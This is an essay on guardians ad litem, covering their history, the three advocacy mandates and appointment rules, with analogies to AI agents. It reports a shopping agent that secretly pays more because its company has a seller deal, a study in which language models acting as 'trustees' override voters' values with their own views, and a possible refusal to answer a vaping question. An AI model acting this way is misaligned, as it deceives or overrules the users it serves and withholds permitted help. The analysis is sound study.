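# Guardians ad litem and AI systems that act for people who cannot supervise them

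## What a guardian ad litem is, and when an advocate goes unsupervised

A guardian ad litem (GAL) is a person whom a court appoints to protect the interests of someone too young or too impaired to take part in a lawsuit alone. The Latin means "for the suit", and the appointment lasts as long as the suit. American courts appoint GALs for children in abuse and neglect cases, for children whose divorcing parents disagree about custody, for minors with an inheritance or an injury claim at stake, and for adults who may need a guardian. Some GALs are lawyers and others are trained volunteers.

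A client normally chooses their lawyer or broker, explains what they want done, reviews the results and can end the arrangement. A four-year-old in a neglect case can do none of this with a GAL. The child is a represented party, meaning someone who has an advocate speaking or acting for them but cannot supervise that advocate. The law has therefore had to find other ways to keep the advocate loyal and competent. A similar problem arises when an AI system does a task for a user who cannot judge the work, or affects people who never asked it for anything.

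### How a GAL differs from other court-appointed roles

A general guardian has much wider powers than a GAL. Lidman and Hollingsworth (1998), in *The Guardian Ad Litem in Child Custody Cases*, quote the definition in Black's Law Dictionary: someone with "general care and control of the person and the estate of his ward". A general guardian may decide where the ward lives, who provides the care and how to pay for it, for years. A GAL's authority covers one case. For adults, the two roles often arise in the same proceeding, because a judge who is deciding whether to impose a guardianship may first appoint a GAL to find out whether the person needs a guardian. The decision matters because an adult under guardianship can lose the right to marry or to vote, as Crowe (2018) notes in *Statutory Provisions For Guardians ad Litem*.

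People more often confuse the GAL with a client-directed attorney, who argues for what the client wants. The attorney may advise against it, but the client decides. Their conversations stay confidential, and the attorney doesn't give the judge a personal opinion about who should win. A GAL typically investigates, writes a report and recommends whatever would serve the represented party's best interests. An advocate might instead follow the person's expressed wishes, or try to work out what they would choose if they were able. Suppose a thirteen-year-old in foster care wants to go home, and her GAL thinks the home is dangerous. The GAL will tell the judge that she should stay in foster care, while a client-directed attorney would argue for sending her home.

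Many GALs are themselves lawyers, which makes it harder to keep the two jobs separate. Crowe searched the guardianship statutes of all fifty states and the District of Columbia and found five states that blur them. In Idaho, New Mexico and South Carolina, the attorney for an adult facing guardianship also takes on a GAL's duties, and in Alabama the court may add them. Delaware's attorney must represent the person as if that person had hired them, and must also file a recommendation with the court. Crowe found no practice guide that adequately explained how to do both jobs at once. In 2017 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for states to adopt, approved a guardianship act that forbids one individual from serving as both. When Crowe wrote, only Maine had enacted it.

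A court-appointed special advocate (CASA) is a trained lay volunteer who speaks for a child's best interests in an abuse or neglect case. The term overlaps with guardian ad litem (GAL), a legal office that a CASA volunteer may hold. According to the U.S. Code's *§ 20321. Findings*, CASA volunteers represented 288,000 children in 2003, more than half of the estimated 540,000 children then in foster care because of abuse or neglect.

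Court visitors, who appear in adult guardianship cases, typically have a background in medicine or social work. A visitor interviews the person, looks at their home, talks to their doctors and reports to the judge. The visitor can ask what the person wants but need not give it any weight in the recommendation. A GAL investigates many of the same things, though a GAL with legal training can also explain the person's rights to them. By Crowe's count, more than a fifth of states require a visitor instead of a GAL, and another 15% require neither. Nearly a third of the states that allow or require GALs in these cases list no duties for them.

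### From land law to child protection

For most of its history, the office of guardian ad litem had little to do with the care of children. Ann Gushurst, in Colorado Lawyer's *Guardians ad Litem* (2022), traces it to Roman law and finds GALs in English common law by 1275. Lidman and Hollingsworth date the earliest English guardians to around the fourteenth century. They describe a guardian named in a father's will to look after his child's interest in land, but not to bring up the child. The idea became linked with *parens patriae*, the doctrine that the king had control over, and a duty of care towards, children and people who could not manage their own affairs. The king delegated this authority through the courts, which eventually took it over.

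Courts then began to appoint GALs for children and incapacitated adults who were parties to a case and either had no guardian or had a usual guardian with an opposing interest. For example, a parent and child might both stand to inherit under the same will. These cases were usually about whether a sum of money was fair, so the GAL had a narrow task and little reason to look into the family's history.

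Child protection made the role far broader. In 1974 the U.S. Congress passed *Public Law 93-247*, the Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act, which offered states grants on conditions that included providing a GAL for the child in every abuse or neglect case that reached a court. Congress authorized $15 million for the first year, but at most a fifth could go to these grants, so the requirement came with very little money. The 1974 text also did not specify who may serve, what training they need or what they should do once appointed.

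Congress filled in some of this in 1996 with *104th Congress Public Law 235*. The law allowed the GAL to be "an attorney or a court appointed special advocate (or both)", which gave federal approval to a volunteer movement that had begun in Seattle in 1977. It also required the GAL to get a clear first-hand understanding of the child's situation and needs, and to make recommendations to the court about the child's best interests. Until then, federal law had for 22 years required an advocate for every such child without requiring the advocate to meet the child. Congress specified "first-hand" because, according to the Administration for Children and Families' *CAPTA, Assurances and Requirements, Guardian Ad Litems*, part of a federal policy manual, it had noted a growing number of cases in which the GAL had no contact with the child and made uninformed recommendations anyway. Congress required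 GALs to be trained in 2003, and in 2010 it added that the training must cover child and adolescent development.

In England, the Lord Chancellor's *Family Proceedings Courts (Children Act 1989) (Amendment) Rules 2001* replaced "guardian ad litem" with "children's guardian" in Children Act cases on 1 April 2001. On the same day the government set up Cafcass, a national service for children in the family courts, which absorbed the existing guardian ad litem services. The rules also separate two jobs that American practice often merges. The children's guardian advises the court on the child's interests, and a solicitor represents the child. The guardian normally appoints and instructs the solicitor, but a child who is able to may instruct the solicitor directly.

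### Why the American Bar Association gave up the term

Lidman and Hollingsworth, who teach law students to represent parents, could not tell their clients what a guardian ad litem (GAL) is or what one would do, and they began their article with that question. They found five definitions in use in custody cases. A GAL could be an investigator who reports to the court, the children's lawyer, an advocate for the children's best interests, a mediator, or some mixture of these.

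The confusion had practical consequences for parents. A witness testifies under oath and faces cross-examination, while a lawyer argues but does not testify. A GAL could do both jobs without the restrictions on either, giving the judge facts and opinions at a hearing without taking the oath. Some wrote their reports after trials they had not attended, when nobody could question them any more. Lidman and Hollingsworth quoted the legal scholar Edmund Morgan, who had complained in 1922, about a different term, of the "marvelous capacity of a Latin phrase to serve as a substitute for reasoning". They wanted courts to drop the Latin and appoint a lawyer, an investigator or a witness, each with rules everyone already knew.

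The American Bar Association (ABA) reached much the same view in its 2003 standards for lawyers who represent children in custody cases. It dropped "guardian ad litem" as too muddled and replaced it with "child's attorney", for a lawyer who represents the child as a client, and "best interests attorney", for one who does not take the child's direction. The Iowa Legislature's *Standards for Representing Children in Custody Cases* (2024) repeats the ABA's explanation that states had used the old term differently and had stretched it to cover such jobs as parenting coordinator, referee, facilitator and arbitrator. Iowa nevertheless kept the term for the best-interests lawyer. Federal law also keeps it, according to the current wording quoted by National CASA/GAL, the volunteers' national association. The term is therefore hard to avoid, but a parent or child can learn very little from it until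 they know which court is using it.

### What an ordinary principal can do

The law of agency covers the usual case of one person acting for another. The person who acts is the agent, and the person for whom they act is the principal. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, take their definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law on the subject. An agency relationship arises when the principal assents to the agent's acting "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the agent agrees to do so. Assent and control together give the principal four checks:

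- choosing who will act, or whether anyone will;
- instructing the agent about what to do;
- checking what the agent did;
- dismissing an agent who does it badly.

Instructions always leave gaps, and agency law lets agents fill them by doing what they reasonably understand the task to require. Riedl and Desai give the example of a principal who wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. and will pay up to $100. If one carrier charges $75 and a more reliable one charges $95, the agent may reasonably pick the more expensive one. An agent who spends $150 may have to cover the extra $50. The law also imposes a duty of loyalty, so the principal doesn't have to rule out every form of self-dealing in advance. But the principal will ask for the $50 only after seeing the bill. Checking matters more than its place in the list suggests, because a principal who doesn't check has little idea when to use the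 other three.

A lawyer is the client's agent, and a Colorado divorce case shows how strong the client's checks on the lawyer are, even when the client may be unfit to use them. In *Marriage of Sorensen*, which Gushurst discusses, a wife's attorneys came to believe she could not make even minor financial decisions. They asked the court to appoint a GAL and told the judge she objected. She promptly fired them. Her new lawyer withdrew the request and assured the court she was competent, and the divorce went ahead to a partial settlement. A third lawyer then argued that mental illness had kept her from understanding any of it. In 2007 the Court of Appeals held that the trial judge should not have denied the first request without a hearing.

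The test that *Sorensen* adopted asks whether a person can understand the proceeding, make critical decisions, communicate with a lawyer and weigh the lawyer's advice. These are roughly the abilities a principal needs to supervise anyone, so a represented party who lacks them also loses the usual checks on an advocate. The court chooses the GAL, who may recommend the opposite of what the party asks for. A small child cannot read the GAL's report, tell whether the investigation behind it was careful, or dismiss the GAL.

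The loss is less complete for older children and some adults, who have options that a two-year-old cannot use. In Nevada, a child of 14 or over can apply for a GAL to be appointed, under a statute that the legal database Trellis reproduces in *Appointment of guardian ad litem*. The English rules let a capable child instruct a solicitor. An adult may also keep an attorney alongside the GAL. When a Colorado probate court dismissed a protected person's lawyer because a GAL had been appointed, the Court of Appeals reversed the decision.

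### Two AI cases

The first AI case involves a user who delegates a task and cannot judge how the system did it. Riedl and Desai imagine someone who asks a shopping agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, but buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The item arrives for less than the limit, and the user never learns about the cheaper offer. They also mention a real incident in which a shopping bot paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs. That was a worse purchase, but the customer could see from the bill what had happened.

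The second case involves a third party, someone an AI system affects who is neither its user nor the company that offers it. Riedl and Desai give the example of a bot that books restaurant tables so that its owner can resell them. Neither the restaurant nor the diner who now has to pay extra for the table delegated anything to the bot.

| | Choose | Instruct | Check | Dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
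| Ordinary principal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Represented party (a young child) | No | No | No | No |
| User who cannot judge the work | Yes | Yes, within limits | No | Yes |
| Third party | No | No | No | No |

The user formally keeps three of the checks, since they picked the shopping agent, told it what to buy and can stop using it tomorrow. But their instructions compete with those of the deployer, the company that offers the system to users. The deployer normally gives the system instructions that the user does not see, and the guidelines that OpenAI published for its models in February 2025 ranked such instructions above the user's. The user also cannot judge the agent's work, which weakens the checks they do have. The user who overpaid by $25, for example, has little reason to dismiss the agent, because as far as they can tell it did well.

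A third party has none of the four. A restaurant that recognizes a bot can protect itself by refusing the booking, but the bot can then try the restaurant next door. Agency law gives third parties some remedies against human agents. If an agent conceals that they are acting for someone else, the third party can hold the agent personally to the contract, and an agent who exceeds their authority may have to pay for the third party's losses. But a bot has no money and cannot be sued. Riedl and Desai think that a restaurant left with an empty table and no card on file could turn only to the bot's developer, if it could work out who that was. The diner who missed out on the table is in an even worse position, and may not even know that a bot took it.

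The third party's row in the table is identical to the young child's. But the child has an advocate whose only job is to protect the child's interests, even if the advocate does so imperfectly. The reservation bot works for its owner, and no court has appointed anyone to speak for the diner.

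## What the advocate should argue for: wishes, substituted judgment or best interests

American courts use three standards, called mandates, to determine what a child's advocate should argue for: the child's wishes, substituted judgment or the child's best interests.

Expressed wishes are what the represented party says they want. This is the client-directed attorney's mandate.

Substituted judgment is another person's estimate of what the party would choose if able to. The American Bar Association's *Model Act Governing the Representation of Children* (2011), a draft law for states to adopt, defines it as what the child would decide if "capable of making an adequately considered decision".

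Best interests means whatever the advocate or the court judges best for the party, regardless of what the party wants. No standard formula exists for deciding this. Courts typically weigh many facts about the child and the caregiver, giving the most weight to the child's safety and well-being, according to *Literature Review of Studies on the Effectiveness of Advocacy Models for Children* (2021) by OPPAGA, the Florida legislature's research office.

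As decision rules, the mandates look like this:

- Expressed wishes: recommend the option the party asks for.
- Substituted judgment: recommend the option *a* with the highest P(*a* | *E*), the probability that the party would choose *a* if able to, given the evidence *E* about them.
- Best interests: recommend the option *a* with the highest expected welfare, which is the sum of P(*s* | *a*) × W(*s*) over every outcome *s* that might follow, where W(*s*) is how good that outcome would be for the party.

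The three standards require different work from the advocate. To follow someone's wishes, an advocate mainly has to listen. To apply substituted judgment, the advocate needs evidence about the person, such as whom they trust and what they have chosen before. A best-interests advocate has to forecast what would happen under each option and decide how much each outcome matters.

### A six-year-old who asks to go home

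Suppose Ruby is six and her father has beaten her. Her mother still lives with him, and Ruby asks to go home. A social worker has found two alternatives. Ruby could live with her aunt, who lives near her school but might let the father visit, or with a trained foster family across town, whom she has never met. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Home | Aunt | Foster family |
|---|---|---|---|
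| What Ruby asks for | Yes | No | No |
| Chance that Ruby would choose it if able | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of further abuse | 40% | 15% | 2% |
| Welfare without further abuse (0 to 100) | 85 | 80 | 75 |
| Welfare with further abuse (0 to 100) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected welfare | 55.0 | 69.5 | 73.7 |

A client-directed attorney would argue for home, because that is what Ruby wants. An advocate using substituted judgment would argue for the aunt, and a GAL arguing for best interests would recommend the foster family (0.98 × 75 + 0.02 × 10 = 73.7). The three could agree on every fact and still recommend different placements.

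The 50% for the aunt has to be based on something. In *When a Child Needs a Lawyer* (1990), Brooks draws on about five years of representing abused and neglected children in New Jersey. She warns that a six-year-old who asks to return to an abusive parent may be afraid of life outside the home, or unable to imagine it. Brooks suggests asking a child of this age indirect questions, such as who wakes him in the morning, who feeds him, and whom he goes to when he is hurt. With these questions, he is less likely to guess what answer the lawyer wants. Suppose Ruby's answers are mostly about her aunt, and her lawyer learns that she thinks she will never see her mother again unless she goes home. The lawyer might reasonably conclude that Ruby would pick her aunt if she understood the choice.

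The GAL's recommendation depends on both the estimated risk of abuse and the GAL's own values. If the aunt promised to keep the father away, and the GAL believed her enough to put the risk of abuse below 9%, the GAL would recommend her. The GAL would also recommend her if the GAL cared more about children growing up among relatives, and scored a safe life with her at 86 instead of 80. The GAL can defend a lower risk with evidence about the aunt, but much of the case for the extra six points is that the GAL values family more.

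These estimates don't change what the client-directed attorney argues for, though a good attorney would discuss them with Ruby. *Attorneys Protect Children's Fundamental Rights* (2026), a guide for legislators from an advocacy group, the Center for the Rights of Abused Children, says that an attorney whose client wants to return to an unsafe home must argue for the return, but can also work out a way to make it safe. If the court ordered Ruby's father to move out and the risk at home fell from 40% to 10%, home would score 77.5, and the GAL would recommend it too.

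### An infant and a fifteen-year-old

If Ruby were three months old, she would have no expressed wishes to follow. Substituted judgment would hardly help either, because a baby has made no choices and holds no views. An honest lawyer might conclude that she would be equally likely to choose any of the three options. To get any further, the lawyer would have to ask what babies generally need, which is what the GAL is already asking.

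At fifteen, Ruby can probably explain why she wants to go home and whether she has thought about what could happen there. If she can, her actual choice is the best evidence of what she would choose if able, so substituted judgment adds nothing to her wishes. Her preference also changes the best-interests calculation, because a teenager placed with strangers against her will may be miserable or run away. If the GAL therefore lowers the welfare of a safe placement to 60 with the foster family and 70 with the aunt, the expected figures become 59 and 61, and the GAL now recommends the aunt. If the GAL also thinks that a fifteen-year-old is better able to call for help, and puts the risk at home at 30%, home comes out slightly ahead at 62.5. The GAL still isn't following Ruby's instructions, and counts her wishes only because ignoring them would make her life worse.

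A fifteen-year-old may also lack sound judgment. Brooks describes adolescents who, after years of psychological deprivation, accept their parents' view of them as the family scapegoat and see no worth in themselves beyond serving the family's needs. A girl like that might give fluent reasons for going home, but those reasons might themselves be a result of the deprivation.

### How the law chooses

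Wisconsin GALs argue for the person's best interests. Under section 48.235(3) of the state's statutes, a GAL "shall consider, but shall not be bound by" the person's wishes. In an abuse or neglect case, the GAL or a trained designee must normally meet the child and, if the child is old enough to communicate, ask about their goals and worries over where they will live. So Ruby's GAL would have to find out that she wants to go home, but could still recommend against it. The GAL would then have to tell the court about the disagreement, and the court could appoint a lawyer for her.

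In Wisconsin, who represents a child depends heavily on the child's age. When someone alleges that a child has been abused, the court must appoint counsel, but if the child is under 12, the judge may appoint a GAL instead. Ruby might have only a GAL at six, but at fifteen she would have her own lawyer, and also a GAL if anyone asked the court to place her outside her home.

The American Bar Association would give every child, including infants, a client-directed attorney before the first hearing. A judge who wants advice about the child's best interests may appoint someone to give it in addition to the attorney. The attorney would use substituted judgment only when a normal relationship with the client isn't reasonably possible, and then only for a limited time or on a particular issue. For example, a seven-year-old might be able to say how often she wants to see her brother without being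 able to weigh up adoption.

A model act takes effect only in states that adopt it. The Center for the Rights of Abused Children counts ten states that guarantee client-directed attorneys to all children in these cases. Arizona joined them through a 2021 law. Its court rules now require a child's attorney to use substituted judgment whenever a normal attorney-client relationship isn't reasonably possible, to tell the judge so, and to start following the child's directions as the child becomes able to give them.

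In Massachusetts, the public defender agency is the Committee for Public Counsel Services. According to its *CAFL Practice Tip of the Month* (2016), a lawyer whose child client cannot speak may use substituted judgment or ask the court for a "next friend", a type of guardian ad litem who takes the child's place and directs the lawyer. Few lawyers ask for one, because many find a next friend redundant and cumbersome.

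A child who can speak but wants something dangerous is a harder case. CPCS tells lawyers to argue for the child's stated preference unless the child cannot make an adequately considered decision and arguing for the preference would put the child at risk of substantial harm. If both conditions are met, the lawyer may still argue for the preference, switch to substituted judgment, or ask for a next friend. Ruby probably meets both. One Massachusetts lawyer could therefore argue that she should go home and another that she should live with her aunt, and both would be following the guidance.

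The ABA has a similar exception for a client with diminished capacity who faces substantial harm and cannot protect herself. It lets the lawyer consult relatives or professionals and disclose as much as needed to protect the child. In extreme cases the lawyer may ask the judge to appoint a best-interests advocate. But the lawyer can never become that advocate, partly because the child may have told the lawyer things in confidence that a best-interests advocate could use against her wishes.

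### The case for best interests, and the advocate's own values

A best-interests advocate can act for a child of any age, whether a baby, a frightened six-year-old or a teenager whose father has told her what to say. *The New Uniform Representation of Children in Abuse, Neglect, & Custody Proceedings Act*, an article about a model law that competes with the ABA's, gives this as one reason to keep best interests as an option. The article also points out that a judge may worry that a client-directed attorney will present only part of the evidence. Ruby's attorney, who is trying to get her home, has little reason to call the neighbor who heard her screaming, but a GAL would want the judge to hear from that neighbor.

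Critics say the advocate's own values will decide the case. The Center for the Rights of Abused Children complains that a GAL's view of best interests is subjective and open to personal bias, with "little to no accountability". For example, a GAL who grew up in a large family might, without noticing, add the six points that moved Ruby from the foster family to her aunt, and another might take six points off because the aunt is poor.

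Defenders can reply that the GAL only makes recommendations, which the judge can reject. Wisconsin requires these to be clear and specific, so the other parties know what to attack. This reply is reasonable when the GAL separates the facts from the values. The judge can check a claim like "The aunt has let the father visit twice," but has to trust the GAL that "Ruby would be better off with the foster family." The ABA also objects that deciding what is best for the child is the judge's job. If the GAL does it too, the judge gets a second opinion on the same question, and nobody argues for what the child wants.

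### The case for wishes, and a child who is frightened or misinformed

The usual argument for following a child's wishes is that the child is a party to the case and should be heard like the other parties. The parents' lawyers argue for the parents and the agency's lawyer argues for the agency. If the child's lawyer argues for what the child wants, the judge hears from every party before deciding what is best. A client-directed attorney also owes the child loyalty and confidentiality, which may make it easier for the child to speak freely.

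But a child may not want what they ask for, or may want it only because they have misunderstood. Ruby thinks going home is the only way to see her mother. Her father may have told her that the family will fall apart without her. Brooks adds that children learn to obey adults, so a child may tell the lawyer whatever the lawyer seems to want to hear. In that case, an attorney who follows the child's stated wishes may be following a parent's wishes or the attorney's own.

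CPCS tells lawyers to test this by looking at how the child reached the decision, not at whether the lawyer agrees with it. The lawyer considers whether the child can give reasons, whether the reasons fit the conclusion, and whether the child has wanted the same thing for a while or is repeating what someone else said. The ABA expects attorneys to advise the child before acting on the child's wishes, and likewise warns them not to treat an unwise choice as proof of incapacity. Without that warning, attorneys could use the exception for diminished capacity whenever they disagreed with the child. An attorney who thought Ruby should stay away from home could always decide that she was too young to know better.

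These tests catch some coerced wishes, and all of them take time with the child. They don't resolve cases in which the child has thought about it, is under no obvious pressure, and still wants to return to someone dangerous. The strongest argument for advocating the child's wishes even then is that the judge can say no. A Massachusetts case suggests how much that matters. Two sisters, Georgette and Lucy, who were 13 and 11 when the trial ended, were not allowed to return to a father who had neglected and abused them. They later asked for a new trial because their own lawyer had argued against their return, and the state's highest court refused. Greaney (2003) wrote for the court in *Care & Protection of Georgette* that the trial judge already knew what the girls wanted, and that the evidence against the father was so overwhelming that no lawyer's argument could realistically have changed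 the result.

The decision supports both sides. If a judge will keep children away from a clearly dangerous parent whatever their lawyer argues, then a lawyer who argues for their wishes does them little harm or good, at least in the clearest cases. The mandate probably matters most when the evidence is mixed, but in those cases a persuasive lawyer could also get a child sent home to be hurt. The court acknowledged that the law was unclear about whether a lawyer must always follow a child's decision, and listed the problems this creates without solving them.

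### The case for substituted judgment, and the need for a past self

Substituted judgment seems like a sensible compromise. The advocate doesn't have to repeat what a frightened child says, but isn't free to impose their own idea of a good life either. It works best for someone who could once decide for themselves. If a woman with dementia spent forty years telling her family that she never wanted to live in an institution, her advocate has plenty of evidence of what she would want, though how accurately anyone can predict another person's choices is a separate question.

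A baby has no such history, and a six-year-old has very little. An advocate told to imagine what a three-month-old would decide if capable of a considered decision also has a strange task, because a three-month-old who could do that would be nothing like the actual client. The advocate has to invent most of the values and preferences that are supposed to be the child's.

The ABA's answer is that the lawyer should rely on facts rather than personal beliefs, observe the child at home, consult experts in child development, and look for solutions that are quick, restrict the child as little as possible and preserve important relationships. This is good advice, but a careful GAL would do nearly all of it. For an infant, the two mandates may differ mainly in who makes the final decision about the child's welfare. A lawyer using substituted judgment leaves that decision to the judge, and must start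 following the child's instructions once the child can give them.

Ruby's lawyer has to decide how much to change Ruby when imagining what she would choose. If the lawyer imagines a Ruby who understands that she can visit her mother, but who still loves her aunt and is still wary of strangers, that Ruby picks the aunt. If the lawyer also gives her an adult's understanding of what repeated abuse does to a child, she may pick the foster family. The more the lawyer improves Ruby's judgment, the more the answer resembles the GAL's. An advocate using substituted judgment should therefore state what they assumed the client would understand and what they think the client would choose.

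### Language models as delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long had a similar argument about elected representatives. A delegate votes as the constituents would, while a trustee votes for what the trustee thinks is good for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative who gave up his judgment for their opinion would betray them.

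Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested both roles on large language models. They used GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 fictional American voters (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). Four models then voted on behalf of each one on ten contested proposals, such as raising the minimum wage, and on five topics where experts largely agree, such as requiring vaccinations for school. The researchers also reversed the wording of every proposal, and they asked each model for its own view, which they called its default, without mentioning any voter.

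As a delegate, the model simply predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it scored how good a yes and a no would be for that voter, from 0 to 100, and the researchers calculated the vote from the scores. They did this in two ways. In one, the model gave each option a short-term score and a long-term score, and the option's total was

*U* = *w* × short-term score + (1 − *w*) × long-term score

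where *w* is the weight on the short term. In the other, the model scored six consecutive five-year periods, and the total was

*U* = *u*₀ + *du*₁ + *d*²*u*₂ + … + *d*⁵*u*₅

where a discount factor *d* close to 1 makes the distant future count almost as much as the present. Either way, the trustee voted yes if yes had the higher total.

One of the fictional voters, Margaret, is a staunch Republican in poor health who helps to support her daughter and grandchildren. As a delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As a trustee, it gave a yes vote a score of 85 for the short term and 90 for the long term, and a no vote 50 and 40, so it would vote for the pension however the two were weighted.

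For Maria, a Republican who cares for her elderly parents, the trustee's vote on universal healthcare depends on how much weight the short term gets relative to the long term. Claude scored yes at 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and no at 75 and 50. The trustee votes no, as her delegate did, if the short term counts for more than half, and yes if it counts for less. Nobody asked Maria how much she cares about the long term. The researchers varied the weight to see what would happen, but in a real product somebody at the company would have to pick one.

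The table gives the share of votes on contested proposals that matched the model's own default, with the trustee weighted heavily towards the long term. The rows for groups of voters show averages across the models.

| | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican voters | 19% | 62% |
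| Independent voters | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic voters | 92% | 86% |
| Voters earning under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Voters earning over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

All four models voted closer to their own default views as trustees, serving the voter's long-term interests, than as delegates. Those defaults leaned liberal on these proposals, so the change affected Republican voters most. Average support for increasing immigration rose from 59% with delegates to 92% with trustees. GALs draw the same familiar complaint, that when told to work out what is good for someone, they tend to choose what they already favor.

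The trustees did better where experts agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and Republican voters' agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off here: a trustee can save people from poorly informed choices but may override their values on questions that have no expert answer. The evidence for the benefit is weaker than it looks, because the models' defaults on the consensus topics nearly always matched the experts. A trustee that merely drifted towards its default would have produced the same improvement. Separating the two explanations would require topics on which the model's default is wrong. GPT-4o mini didn't show the improvement. As a trustee it agreed with the experts slightly less often on average, and its votes on tariffs and genetically modified food changed with the wording.

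Because the voters were fictional, nobody could check whether the delegates predicted them correctly or whether the trustees' votes would have been good for them. The four models are also well behind today's best. The larger model from each company showed the bigger gap between delegate and trustee on contested proposals. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, but there is no reason to assume the problem goes away as models improve.

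The experiment also left out substituted judgment. The delegate predicted how Margaret would vote, and the trustee estimated what would be good for her, but no model predicted how she would vote if she had studied the proposal carefully. Fulay and colleagues mention a similar idea, the "extrapolated volition" that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2004. An AI using it would follow the values people would hold if they were better informed and more rational and had more time to think. It would face the same problem as Ruby's lawyer, since it would have to decide how much better informed and more rational to assume Margaret was when predicting her opinion.

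### A user who asks for the best vape

In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that conversational AI systems should meet the standard of a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to act for another's benefit, such as a lawyer or doctor. He considers the objection that this duty would make a system overbearing. It might, for example, refuse to give a user tips on the best vape because vaping is bad for them.

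A system following expressed wishes would compare the products and recommend one. Under substituted judgment, the answer would depend on the user. If they told the system last month that they were desperate to give up nicotine, they would probably decide, on reflection, not to buy a vape. If they smoke a pack of cigarettes a day and are trying to switch, they would probably buy one. A system that knew neither fact would have to ask or guess. A best-interests system would weigh the harm to the user's health against what they get from vaping. Its answer would depend heavily on how much weight it gave to the pleasure, which is the same kind of judgment as the six points for Ruby's aunt.

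Erickson would have the system give the information, warn about the risks, and refuse only egregious requests, such as illegal or highly unethical ones. To decide which requests to refuse, he suggests asking whether a harm is acute or chronic, how severe and how likely it is, and whether it falls on the user or on other people. Vaping mostly does slow damage to the person who vapes, which favors answering. But he doesn't assign weights to these factors, so a more cautious company could apply the same list and refuse.

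Although Erickson writes about best interests, his answer on vaping is much closer to a client-directed attorney's. This seems right for an adult, who can understand the warning, is risking their own lungs, and can buy a vape in a shop if the system refuses to help. But a fifteen-year-old might ask the same question, and the system might not know their age. Ruby's lawyer can argue for sending her home because a judge will decide whether she goes, whereas nobody reviews the vape recommendation before the fifteen-year-old acts on it.

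## Who appoints the advocate, and how independent it is

A GAL's mandate determines what they argue for, but other people choose the GAL, set the qualifications for the role, pay the GAL and can remove them. An adult who hires a lawyer holds all of these powers except setting the qualifications, which the state does, while a child in a neglect case holds none. The law tries to protect the child by dividing the powers among people with different interests and by not letting those with the most to gain serve as GAL.

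### The four powers in a neglect case

In an American neglect case, the judge normally chooses the GAL. The Wisconsin statute, reproduced on FindLaw, would require the judge to appoint one for Ruby, the six-year-old whose father beat her, when the social worker recommended placing her with her aunt or the foster family.

State legislatures and supreme courts usually set the qualifications, and they differ on what a GAL needs to know. A Wisconsin GAL must be a lawyer admitted to practice in the state. Vermont relies on volunteers, many of them retired, according to the Vermont Judiciary's *Guardian ad Litem Program*. The Judiciary tells applicants that they need no particular education or profession.

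The power to pay a guardian ad litem (GAL) is the one most likely to go to someone with a stake in the case. A Wisconsin judge can order one or both parents to pay the GAL, or make the county pay if the parents are poor or charging them would be unfair. In some uncontested adoptions, the couple who want to adopt must pay the GAL who advises the judge on whether the adoption is good for the child. The judge limits the couple's leverage by setting the rate, and can make them put the money in escrow before the final order so they can't withhold it if they dislike the advice. The couple also can't choose or fire the GAL.

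The judge also decides whether to remove a GAL. In Vermont, only the judge can assign or remove one. In Wisconsin, the GAL, any party or the child may ask the judge at any time to end the appointment. Unless the judge ends it early, the appointment lasts until the final order, or until the end of any appeal in which the GAL takes part.

### Interested parties, their relatives and their lawyers

Under section 48.235(2) of the Wisconsin statutes, a GAL cannot be an interested party in the case, a relative or representative of an interested party, or anyone who appears in the case as a party's lawyer or court-appointed special advocate. In Ruby's case, the ban would exclude her parents, their lawyers and probably anyone who works for the agency that wants to move her. If Ruby's aunt is her mother's sister, the ban would exclude the aunt too, even if she is a lawyer.

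Because of the ban, the judge doesn't have to decide whether a particular person is biased. Ruby's aunt may be completely honest and may know Ruby better than any stranger could, but the judge would find it hard to tell whether she was recommending her own home for Ruby's sake or her own. The disadvantage is that the GAL begins the case knowing much less about Ruby than her aunt does, though the aunt can still tell the GAL what she knows.

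The ban applies one case at a time, so it doesn't stop a lawyer who represents the county in other cases from serving as Ruby's GAL, although the general ethics rules for lawyers might. It also doesn't cover a GAL's relationship with the judge.

### Training, and lawyers who depend on one judge

National CASA/GAL asks volunteers to complete 30 hours of training before their first case and 12 more each year after that. Wisconsin's supreme court has its own training rules for lawyers who want GAL appointments. Training can teach a GAL to interview a frightened child or notice signs of neglect, but it does little to make the GAL independent. Whoever writes the course can influence what the GAL later thinks is best for a child.

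A well-trained GAL may still need the judge's goodwill. Suppose a lawyer in a rural county gets forty appointments a year, all from the only judge who hears neglect cases. The lawyer thinks the judge was wrong to send a child home. Wisconsin lets a GAL appeal, but this GAL would be appealing a ruling by the judge who assigns next year's cases. The lawyer might also hesitate to ask for a two-day hearing when the judge has set aside an hour.

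It is hard to know how often this changes what a GAL does, because a GAL who decides not to appeal for fear of losing work rarely says so. (Wisconsin does require a GAL who stays out of someone else's appeal to give written reasons.) Repeat appointments also have an advantage. A judge who has read forty of a lawyer's reports has a good idea of whether the lawyer visits the children and gets the facts right, and can stop appointing a lawyer who doesn't. A rota would make lawyers less dependent on the judge, but it would assign as many children to careless lawyers as to careful ones.

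The other common remedy is to let an office that employs or supervises the GALs make the appointments. Minnesota has a board for this. The GAL then has to please the office instead of the judge, so it matters who runs the office.

### Ireland moves its GALs into a government department

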